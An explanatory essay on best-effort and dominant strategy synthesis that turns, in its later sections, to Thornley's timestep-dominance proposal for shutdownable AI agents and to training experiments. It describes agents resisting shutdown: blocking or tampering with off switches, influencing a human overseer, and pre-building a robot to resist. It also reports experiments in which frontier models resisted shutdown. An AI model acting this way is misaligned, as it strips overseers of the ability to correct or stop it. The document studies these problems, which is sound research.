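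Often no winning strategy exists. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) describes a robot that builds an arch of blocks beside a person who can move them. The person can always take the arch apart, so the usual algorithm reports that the task is impossible and returns no strategy. By the worst-case standard, trying to build the arch is no better than standing still, even if the person would leave the blocks alone.

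### A robot at a closed door

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to Omar's office. Only Omar can open the door, and the robot has enough power to wait for one minute. If it drives away, it will not have time to come back.

| | Omar opens the door if the robot waits | Omar keeps the door shut |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, and go in if the door opens | delivered | not delivered |
| Wait, but stay outside | not delivered | not delivered |
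| Drive away | not delivered | not delivered |

No strategy is winning, because Omar may keep the door shut. But waiting and going in dominates the other two strategies.

In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021) have the algorithm look for an undominated strategy, which they call a best-effort strategy. They compare strategies across every way Omar might respond to the robot, as in the repaired version of Nora's camera table.

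A best-effort strategy acts differently depending on the robot's prospects:

- If the robot can guarantee success, it does so. Once the door is open, it must go in.
- If success is possible but not certain, the robot keeps it possible. While the door is shut and there is still time, it must wait.
- If success is impossible, the robot may do anything its surroundings allow. After the minute is up, it may go home or block the corridor.

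If the robot had a key, it would have a winning strategy, and the best-effort strategies would be exactly the winning ones. A strategy that relies on Omar and never uses the key would then be dominated.

### Why an undominated strategy always exists

A controller without a deadline has infinitely many strategies, but at least one is always undominated, unlike in the number game, where every number was dominated by a larger one. Under one such strategy, the controller follows a plan that guarantees the goal whenever one exists. Otherwise it picks a course of events that leads to success, if there is one, and does its part as long as the environment does. If the environment departs from that course, the controller picks again.

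No other strategy dominates this one. If a rival succeeds in an environment where this strategy fails, the two must make different moves at some point. Success was not yet certain at that point, because this strategy went on to fail, and it was not yet impossible, because the rival went on to succeed. So there is another possible environment that behaves the same way up to that point, then lets this strategy succeed after its move but defeats the rival after the rival's move. The rival therefore does not dominate this strategy.

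The proof relies on environments that behave in very peculiar ways, which is also why dominance rules out so few strategies. Suppose the robot has unlimited time and power, and spins in the corridor for an hour before going to the door. Omar might open the door only to robots that have spun for an hour, so going straight to the door does not dominate spinning first. The name "best effort" therefore overstates the requirement. The robot must not throw away its last chance to succeed, but it does not have to hurry or choose the strategy most likely to work.

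### What it costs to compute

In their 2021 paper, subtitled "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up", Aminof and colleagues prove that best-effort synthesis and ordinary synthesis are both 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. An algorithm that took 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps would need 65,536 steps for n = 4 and more than 4 billion for n = 5. The best upper bound they could derive from earlier work had four levels of exponentials instead of two.

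Their algorithm solves two main games on the same map of positions. In the first, the environment is an opponent, and the algorithm finds the positions from which the controller can guarantee the goal. The second game finds where success is possible if the environment cooperates. The strategy follows the solution to the first game wherever that guarantees success, and the solution to the second everywhere else. If a winning strategy exists, the algorithm returns one, so engineers lose little by using it instead of the ordinary method.

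Real problems are often easier than the worst case. In robot planning, the goal is typically short and the description of the surroundings long, and the running time grows doubly exponentially only with the length of the goal. For such problems, De Giacomo and colleagues found that best-effort strategies took only a little more computation than winning ones. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2025) compares several implementations and finds that one adds only a minor overhead to standard tools.

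### Assumptions about the environment

Engineers usually know something about how the environment behaves. If they know that Omar always opens the door to a waiting robot, they can delete the second column, and waiting becomes a winning strategy. They could also keep both columns and change the goal to "if Omar always opens the door to a waiting robot, deliver the parcel". Either method can replace the other when engineers want a winning strategy, but the second can give very bad results when they want an undominated one.

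Aminof and colleagues illustrate this with the *Star Wars* droid C-3PO, which has to load boxes onto a cargo ship. The port will dismantle the droid if it stops loading while boxes are waiting, or if it has not finished when the ship leaves. The droid's goal is to survive until a friend rescues it. If we consider only environments that follow these rules, every undominated strategy keeps loading while boxes are waiting and rescue is still possible.

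Suppose we change the goal to "if the port follows its rules, survive until rescue". An undominated strategy can then start with loading nothing. The port might break its rules by sparing an idle droid, which would meet the new goal because its condition would be false. The same port might react to a hard-working droid by sending the ship off early and then dismantling the droid according to the rules. So loading does not dominate idling, even though a port that follows its rules is certain to dismantle an idle droid.

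A conditional goal can also reward a controller for making the condition false. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room, provided every door keeps opening. The robot can meet this goal without cleaning anything by standing where it keeps one door shut. Deleting columns is better because the robot then gets no credit for making an assumption false.

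### Dominant strategies

A dominant strategy succeeds in every case where any strategy could. Waiting and going in is dominant for the robot with one door. But suppose Omar's office has two doors, and the robot has time to try only one:

| | Omar opens only the east door | Omar opens only the west door |
|---|---|---|
| Try the east door | delivered | not delivered |
| Try the west door | not delivered | delivered |

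Both strategies are undominated, but neither is dominant. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2023) prove in *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies* that a dominant strategy exists exactly when at most one move keeps success possible wherever the controller cannot yet guarantee success. The robot with two doors has two moves that keep success possible at the start.

One of their examples fails this test. A robot can clean one of two rooms at each step, and must clean up any dirt as soon as it appears. They call it dominant to clean room A when A is dirty and room B otherwise. But when both rooms are clean, going to either one leaves success possible. The environment might dirty both rooms at once if the robot goes to B, but never add dirt again if it goes to A. The strategy would then fail where going to A would succeed, so it is dominant only if the dirt does not depend on what the robot does.

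Werner Damm and Bernd Finkbeiner had earlier defined dominance in this narrower way. They compare strategies only against fixed sequences of events, which the controller's behaviour does not affect. On their definition, the cleaning robot does have a dominant strategy.

We saw the drawback with Nora's camera. Suppose she needs to keep at least eight seedlings. With or without a camera, she succeeds if the thief stays away and fails if he comes, so both choices are dominant in Damm and Finkbeiner's sense. But if the thief avoids cameras, only the camera saves the seedlings. Aminof and colleagues call the restriction "severe", which seems fair when the environment contains people.

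### Building components separately

Damm and Finkbeiner wanted to build the components of a system one at a time. A single component rarely has a winning strategy, because the system's goal usually depends on the other components too. A dominant strategy can fail only when the component could not have prevented the failure.

They also proved that a dominant strategy exists exactly when there is a single weakest assumption about the environment that makes a winning strategy possible. With one door, that assumption is that Omar opens it to a waiting robot. With two doors, either "Omar opens the east door" or "Omar opens the west door" would be enough, and neither is weaker than the other. When such a single weakest assumption exists, engineers can make it a requirement for the next component.

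Finkbeiner and Passing (2020), in *Dependency-based Compositional Synthesis*, explain when dominant strategies for components combine into a dominant strategy for the whole system. The strategies combine this way when the goal is that something bad never happens, such as two robots colliding in a doorway, but they may not when the goal is that something eventually happens.

Suppose two programs must each eventually send a message. Each has a dominant strategy of waiting for the other's message before sending its own. If the other message never comes, the goal fails anyway. If it does come, there is still time to reply, because "eventually" sets no deadline. But if both programs wait, neither ever sends a message.

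A collision happens at a particular moment, so we can ask which component could still have avoided it. If the components instead wait forever, it never becomes too late to send a message. With a deadline, however, waiting is no longer dominant. If both messages must go out within ten steps, a program that waits may receive the other message at the tenth step and have no time to reply, when sending at once would have succeeded.

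In *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness*, Finkbeiner and Passing (2022) develop this idea of a bound and propose delay-dominance, which penalizes a program if another strategy would have made progress sooner. Their 2020 method instead builds the components one at a time, so each can rely on those already built.

Best-effort strategies do not solve the problem. Two best-effort programs can also wait for each other forever, because waiting for the other message keeps success possible and is therefore best-effort too.

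### Assuming that others avoid dominated strategies

In *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015) give each agent its own goal. Each agent then needs an undominated strategy that achieves its goal whatever undominated strategies the others use. Restricting everyone to undominated strategies is the first round of the elimination we used to predict what the ice cream sellers would do.

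It also resolves the two-message case. Once the first program has sent its message, the second can guarantee the goal by replying, so any strategy on which it never replies is dominated. Sending the message is therefore enough for the first program to get a reply. Waiting indefinitely no longer qualifies, because the second program might be waiting too.

Brenguier and colleagues give the example of a scheduler that decides when a computer runs two tasks. It must never run both at once. It must run task 1 within three rounds of a request, and task 2 exactly three rounds after a request. A device driver makes the requests, and its goal is to keep requesting both tasks forever without repeating a request before the scheduler has run that task.

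Neither the driver nor the scheduler has a winning strategy. The driver can overwhelm the scheduler by constantly requesting both tasks, and the scheduler can defeat the driver by never running anything. But each strategy also defeats the goal of the agent using it, so both are dominated. The scheduler can succeed against a driver that avoids dominated strategies. For example, if both requests arrive together, it can run task 1 first and task 2 when it falls due.

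Several older synthesis rules accept a solution in which the scheduler and the driver follow a fixed sequence of actions, and if either deviates, the other acts to make it fail. This makes little sense for an operating system and a device driver. Under the assume-admissible rule, any acceptable scheduler works with any acceptable driver, so two teams can choose them independently. The scheduler still meets its goal if someone replaces the driver with any other undominated one.

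Such strategies do not always exist. For the two drivers who must swerve to avoid each other, neither direction is dominated, so neither driver can rule out a crash. *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (2017) extends the rule to simultaneous choices like this one, but the drivers still need a convention. The rule also requires engineers to know what the other agents want. The robot can expect Omar to open the door if he wants his parcel, but not if he mainly wants to be left alone.

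### Costs, several goals and learning

When success is all that matters, an undominated strategy guarantees success whenever that is possible. This is no longer true when strategies are also judged by the resources they use. Suppose the robot can reach Omar by a long route that always works and uses 10 units of energy. Waiting at the door instead uses 2 units if Omar opens it, but the robot runs out of power if he doesn't. Neither choice dominates the other, so an undominated controller may give up a guaranteed delivery for a chance to save 8 units.

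Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024), in *Beyond Winning Strategies*, call this kind of behaviour overly optimistic. They propose strategies that are undominated and guarantee the goal within an energy budget whenever a guarantee is possible. Under this rule, a robot with a budget of at least 10 units must take the long route. The rule seems a sensible default for a robot near people, though it would forbid waiting at the door however reliable Omar is.

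*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) addresses controllers that cannot meet all their goals. It arranges the goals in tiers, each harder than the last. The controller guarantees as many tiers as it can and keeps as many of the others as possible achievable. The running time grows with the square of the number of tiers. Tiers can also limit what a robot does after a failure. If the first tier is "end up at the charger" and the second is "deliver the parcel and end up at the charger", a robot that can still reach the charger must end up there when Omar keeps the door shut.

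Tiers require each goal to include the one before. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026) drops this requirement and finds, in a single computation, all the largest sets of goals that a controller can guarantee together. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) lets users give goals different weights and produces strategies that exploit the environment's observed behavior. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies the best-effort idea to models whose probabilities are uncertain.

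Krishna and colleagues go further and have the robot learn about its environment. In the usual worst-case model, an opponent can shut each door just as the cleaning robot arrives. Krishna and colleagues instead assume that the robot's movements don't affect which doors keep opening, as long as it doesn't block them, and that those doors never stay shut longer than some fixed time.

Before the robot starts work, Krishna and colleagues' method computes one strategy for each set of doors that might keep opening, so ten doors require 1,024 strategies. At each step, the robot picks one of these at random, increasingly favouring those that fit what it has seen. They prove that, under their assumptions, the robot settles on the right strategy with probability 1. In tests of their prototype, Grace, this took at most a few hundred steps, and Grace solved problems on which the comparison method ran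 out of time.

Unlike dominance, this method gives the robot a reason to prefer a door that has opened often over one that never has. But its assumption fails if Omar opens the door only when he hears the robot outside.

### Two undominated controllers for one task

Suppose two companies build best-effort controllers for the robot with two doors. One always tries the east door and the other always tries the west. Both controllers are undominated, but they succeed on different days. Aminof and colleagues say that choosing between two best-effort strategies that are not dominant is "always a gamble", because each succeeds in some cases where the other fails.

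Two dominant controllers, by contrast, succeed and fail in exactly the same cases. They also make the same moves until success is either certain or impossible, after which their moves may differ.

An overseer who knows only that a controller is best-effort can predict that it will succeed whenever it can guarantee success, and that it will never rule out success while success is still possible. He cannot predict which option it will try. If he knows that the controller is dominant, he can predict whether it will succeed against any given behaviour of the environment. An overseer should therefore ask which kind of strategy a controller has. The 2023 algorithm reports whether its strategy is winning, dominant or only best-effort, and its worst-case complexity is in the same class as that of ordinary synthesis.

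A best-effort strategy may also become dominated when engineers rule out some of the environment's behaviours, whereas a dominant strategy stays dominant. Suppose Omar may open the east door, the west door or neither. Trying the west door is best-effort. If engineers learn that he never opens the west door, trying it is dominated by trying the east door. If they then learn that he never opens the east door either, trying the west door is best-effort again, because no strategy works. So an overseer who approved the controller for being best-effort has to check it again whenever the assumptions change.

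An overseer with a copy of the program can avoid some of this uncertainty by running it to see which door it picks. Omar has no copy, so if he knows only that the robot will do its best, he can't tell which door to open, and he may wait at one while the robot waits at the other. The designers could prevent this by having the robot always try the east door and telling Omar so.

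## A dominance rule for AI agents that can be shut down

A best-effort robot can be hard to switch off. If someone reaches for the off switch before the robot has delivered Omar's parcel, and only blocking the switch would keep delivery possible, a best-effort strategy requires the robot to block it. Many other goals create the same incentive, because an agent can rarely achieve much once its overseers shut it down.

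The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a dominance rule meant to remove this incentive. An agent that follows it should shut down when told to, make no attempt to prevent or hasten shutdown, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

### Comparing acts at each shutdown time

Suppose an agent earns money for its user. It will have earned $10 if its overseers shut it down early and $20 if they do so late, and the two are equally likely. For $1, it can tamper with the shutdown button and make a late shutdown 90% likely:

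| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Chance of late shutdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |
| Pay to tamper | 9 | 19 | 90% | 18 |

Tampering has higher expected utility. But leaving the button alone is better by $1 in both shutdown columns, so a rule based only on those columns forbids tampering.

Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, calls this relation timestep dominance. The definition divides time into steps. One act timestep-dominates another when:

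1. given shutdown at any particular step, its expected total value is at least as high as the other act's;
2. given shutdown at some step, its expected total value is higher.

Both acts must also leave the same shutdown times possible, and "never" counts as one of the times. The rule still uses probabilities within each column. For example, if the agent's earnings before an early shutdown depend on the stock market, the entry in that column is a probability-weighted average.

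Tampering makes a late shutdown more likely, so the columns here depend on the act, as they did with Nora's camera. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that dominance misleads people in such cases because they care which column they end up in. Nora would rather have 11 seedlings with a camera than 4 without one. The agent has no such preference between an early shutdown with $10 and a late one with $19, so it gains nothing by making the late one more likely.

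### Preferences with gaps

Thornley defines an agent as preferring one option to another if it always chooses the first, and as lacking a preference if it sometimes chooses each. Thornley proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is one possible course of the agent's life up to shutdown. The agent should prefer $20 to $10 when shutdown comes at the same time in both cases, but lack a preference whenever the shutdown times differ, however much money is at stake.

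To have no reason to delay or hasten shutdown, the agent needs incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it has no preference and still has none when one option gets better. Ordinary indifference lacks this property. If an agent were indifferent between an early shutdown with $10 and a late one with $10, adding a dollar to the late one would make the agent prefer it. The agent could therefore be indifferent between a given early shutdown and a late one for at most one amount of money in the late one. Any other amount would give it a reason to delay or hasten shutdown.

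Thornley compares this to choosing an ice cream. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Adding raisins to the mint might make that person prefer pistachio, but no improvement, however large, is supposed to make the agent prefer one shutdown time to another.

Thornley argues that such an agent would not choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it, because a competent agent in the real world never regards any shutdown time as certain or impossible. Its acts only change the probabilities. If an ice cream shop picked each customer's flavour by spinning a wheel, a customer with no preference between the flavours would not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. If the agent reasons the same way, it will not give anything up to change when shutdown is likely to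 come.

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley planned to train agents to follow timestep dominance as well as POST. The 2025 paper renames the rule Neutrality and derives it from POST and a few conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy. An agent that follows the rule never resists shutdown if every way of resisting uses up something it could have used for its goals. This holds whether the agent wants to make paperclips or help its user. An overseer could therefore predict, without knowing the agent's values, that it will allow shutdown. Ordinary dominance did not let Nora's neighbour make that kind of prediction.

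### Choosing among the acts that remain

Timestep dominance leaves many choices open. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it has not been shut down by then. Taking the dollar is better if shutdown comes before the investment pays out, and investing is better if it comes after, so neither act timestep-dominates the other.

The 2025 paper adds a stronger rule, Neutrality+, to settle such cases. The agent adds up an act's expected values across the possible shutdown times and ignores how likely the act makes each time. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. In the tampering example, leaving the button alone scores 30 and tampering scores 28, so the agent leaves it alone. Designers can give some shutdown times more weight than others, as long as the weights do not change with the act.

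Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save money and avoid injuries. Likewise, a robot that follows the rule has a reason to wait for a gap in traffic, because getting hit by a car doesn't count as shutdown. The collision would leave the robot broken and earning nothing until the shutdown signal came.

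### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues train an agent to choose randomly between shutdown times by having it repeat the same task many times with no memory of earlier attempts. The agent gets less reward for choosing a shutdown time that it has already chosen often. It can't alternate between the times because it doesn't remember its last choice, so its best policy is to choose at random.

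Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, use small grids in which an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. They multiply the reward for each coin by

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k),

where i is the number of the current attempt, a is how many earlier attempts had the same length, k is how many lengths are available, and λ is a constant below 1. They also divide the coin's value by the most that the agent could have collected in an attempt of that length, so long attempts do not earn more just because they are long.

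With two possible lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent's reward on its second attempt is multiplied by about 0.95 if it repeats the length it chose first and 1.05 if it switches. If it repeats the same length every time, the factor falls to about 0.2 by the 32nd attempt, the last in each series.

Thornley and colleagues' earlier *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) proved that the best policies under this reward choose every length equally often and collect as much as possible within each. But it tested only simple agents in a single grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 multiple-choice versions of the task and tested it on 1,000 more. For comparison, they trained other agents with an ordinary reward for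 coins.

In the results below, usefulness is the share of the available coin value that an agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often:

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
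| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

The new reward clearly made the agents choose more randomly, but a neutrality of 0.75 can still mean an uneven split. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time in every grid would score about 0.74. Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the PPO and A2C agents were more useful, and suspect that random choices kept these agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

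In the most relevant test, the language model could resist shutdown by influencing a human overseer. Influencing the overseer had the higher expected reward, but preserving oversight had the higher reward for a given length. Across 100 prompts, the model with ordinary training influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the model with the new training did so 47% of the time.

That is a large reduction, but timestep dominance requires the model to preserve oversight every time. A rate of 47% is about what we would expect from a model that had learned to toss a coin whenever shutdown was at stake. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training can make agents choose randomly between shutdown times, but not the claim that such agents will refuse to give anything up for a later shutdown. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether agents trained on POST also follow Neutrality+.

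A reader commenting on *The Shutdown Problem* doubts that training could instill timestep dominance so that it carries over reliably to new situations. Thornley gives three reasons for optimism. Trainers can easily see how long an attempt lasted, so they are unlikely to reward the wrong behaviour. The pattern is simpler than "do what humans want", so it may be easier to learn. Training can also start before the agent can deceive its trainers. These are reasons to try the method, but the tests with grids and multiple-choice questions are too simple to show whether it would work on an agent that understands what its overseers are doing.

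### When resistance is free or brings good news

If tampering doesn't lower the payoffs, both acts in the first table yield 10 or 20, so neither timestep-dominates the other. One tie-breaker Thornley considered in 2024 was to choose the remaining act with the highest expected value. The agent would then tamper, because tampering has an expected value of 19 and leaving the button alone has an expected value of 15. Neutrality+ removes this incentive because both acts score 30, but an agent that breaks ties at random would still tamper some of the time.

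Thornley replies that resistance nearly always uses some time, energy or computing power, and that overseers can penalize it further, for example by refusing to trade with agents they catch resisting. An agent might still block shutdown by accident if the best site for its paperclip factory were on top of the shutdown button. Several separate off switches would greatly reduce that danger.

A harder case arises when the agent would learn something about its own abilities by surviving. Suppose that if it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip when shutdown comes early and 3 when it comes late. If it resists, it makes none before an early shutdown, but if it survives, it learns that it is powerful enough to make 10. Neither option timestep-dominates the other, and Neutrality+ favours resisting, by a total of 10 to 4.

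Thornley expects such an agent to resist only feebly, because surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. In one version of the example, feeble resistance raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 10.01%. Surviving without resisting would also be good news, since it would suggest the overseers are content to let the agent continue. Both replies are plausible, but they depend on what the agent believes about itself and its overseers, so an overseer can no longer rely on the rule alone.

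The agent can also change how strongly a late shutdown indicates bad news. Suppose it will soon receive good or bad news, with equal probability. After bad news, it earns $2 in total and shutdown comes late. After good news, it earns $2 if shutdown comes early and $5 if shutdown comes late, but the chance of late shutdown is only 20%. Before the news arrives, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown after good news and raise that chance to 80%.

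If the robot costs nothing to build, building it timestep-dominates not building it. An early shutdown is worth $2 either way. With the robot, more of the late shutdowns follow good news, which raises their average value from $2.50 to $3.33. The rule therefore requires the agent to arrange in advance for shutdown to be resisted, even though the rule was meant to prevent resistance.

Thornley points out that the agent would not pay to resist after hearing the news, and that Neutrality+ forbids building the robot if it costs $1. But with the same numbers, Neutrality+ requires the agent to build the robot if it costs less than about 42 cents. So a small cost deters direct resistance but may not deter building the robot. Thornley also argues that an agent will use the cheapest method and will not pay extra to hide it, so overseers will probably notice. That seems reasonable unless the cheapest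 method is also hard to notice.

### Whether the gaps would last

Incomplete preferences can leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose an agent is due a late shutdown with $20, and someone offers to swap it for an early shutdown with $10. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. It may then swap the early shutdown for a late one with $15, which leaves it $5 worse off.

John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that preferences of this kind lead agents to play strictly dominated strategies. Sami Petersen rejects this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which offers theorems about how agents with such preferences can avoid exploitation. Thornley proposes that the agent make a plan and stick to it, so that it would refuse the late $15 if it had already given up the late $20. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past options affect a choice in this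 way, but Thornley replies that it is enough if engineers can train agents to do it.

Thornley acknowledged in 2024 that this remedy has a side effect. An agent that keeps to such plans gradually acts as if it were filling in its missing preferences, and after enough varied choices it may behave as if none had been missing. It might also fill them in deliberately to protect itself. Thornley suggests that timestep dominance would prevent the deliberate change, because making it would use up resources and bring the agent no benefit at any given shutdown time. But this works only if the agent already follows the rule reliably, and the language model that influenced its overseer 47% of the time did not.

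### What neutrality costs

An agent that ignores its effect on the time of shutdown may take foolish risks. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can work for $1 or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if its overseers let it continue. They will almost certainly let it continue if it works and shut it down if it steals:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Chance of late shutdown | Expected value |
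|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 101 | 99% | 100 |
| Steal | 2 | 102 | 1% | 3 |

Stealing timestep-dominates working, so the agent steals, even though working is worth $97 more on average.

Thornley argues that an agent that can be shut down has to be reckless in this way. If we relabel "work" as "disable the shutdown button" and "steal" as "leave the button alone and concentrate on earning", the numbers could stay the same. An agent that cares only about money and would work in the first case would therefore disable the button in the second. It could avoid both mistakes if it also disliked tampering for its own sake, but Thornley doubts that trainers can reliably instill that dislike.

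But overseers can shut the thief down and retrain it to care about not stealing. If that lowers the value of stealing by 2 in both columns, working timestep-dominates stealing. This works well for mistakes that overseers can detect and undo, but retraining an agent does not reverse lasting harm it has already caused.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality also makes agents less productive, and compares neutral agents to a tax dodger who reasons that they will be better off not having paid, whether or not they are jailed. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or, by pressing a button, 100 in a longer one. An agent trained to choose each length equally often collects 50.5 coins on average, although it could always collect 100. It still gets a perfect score for usefulness on Cullen and colleagues' measure, which compares each run only with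 the best possible run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the everyday idea of usefulness, but say that an agent that always chose the longer run would be liable to resist shutdown.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that continuing would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of cases. When asked to allow shutdown, o3 resisted in 2% of cases and GPT-5 in 0%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Thorstad regards this as weak evidence about catastrophes, since the models were only finishing a list of problems, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated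 the resistance in three leading models by giving clearer instructions.

Thorstad also argues that an agent with some concern for people would treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that continuing is dangerous. Thornley intends the proposal for agents that lack this concern, as a third line of defence in case trainers fail both to align an agent with human wishes and to make it averse to resisting shutdown. But trainers would have to add it before they knew whether the first two had worked, so even a well-meaning agent would give up some useful work.
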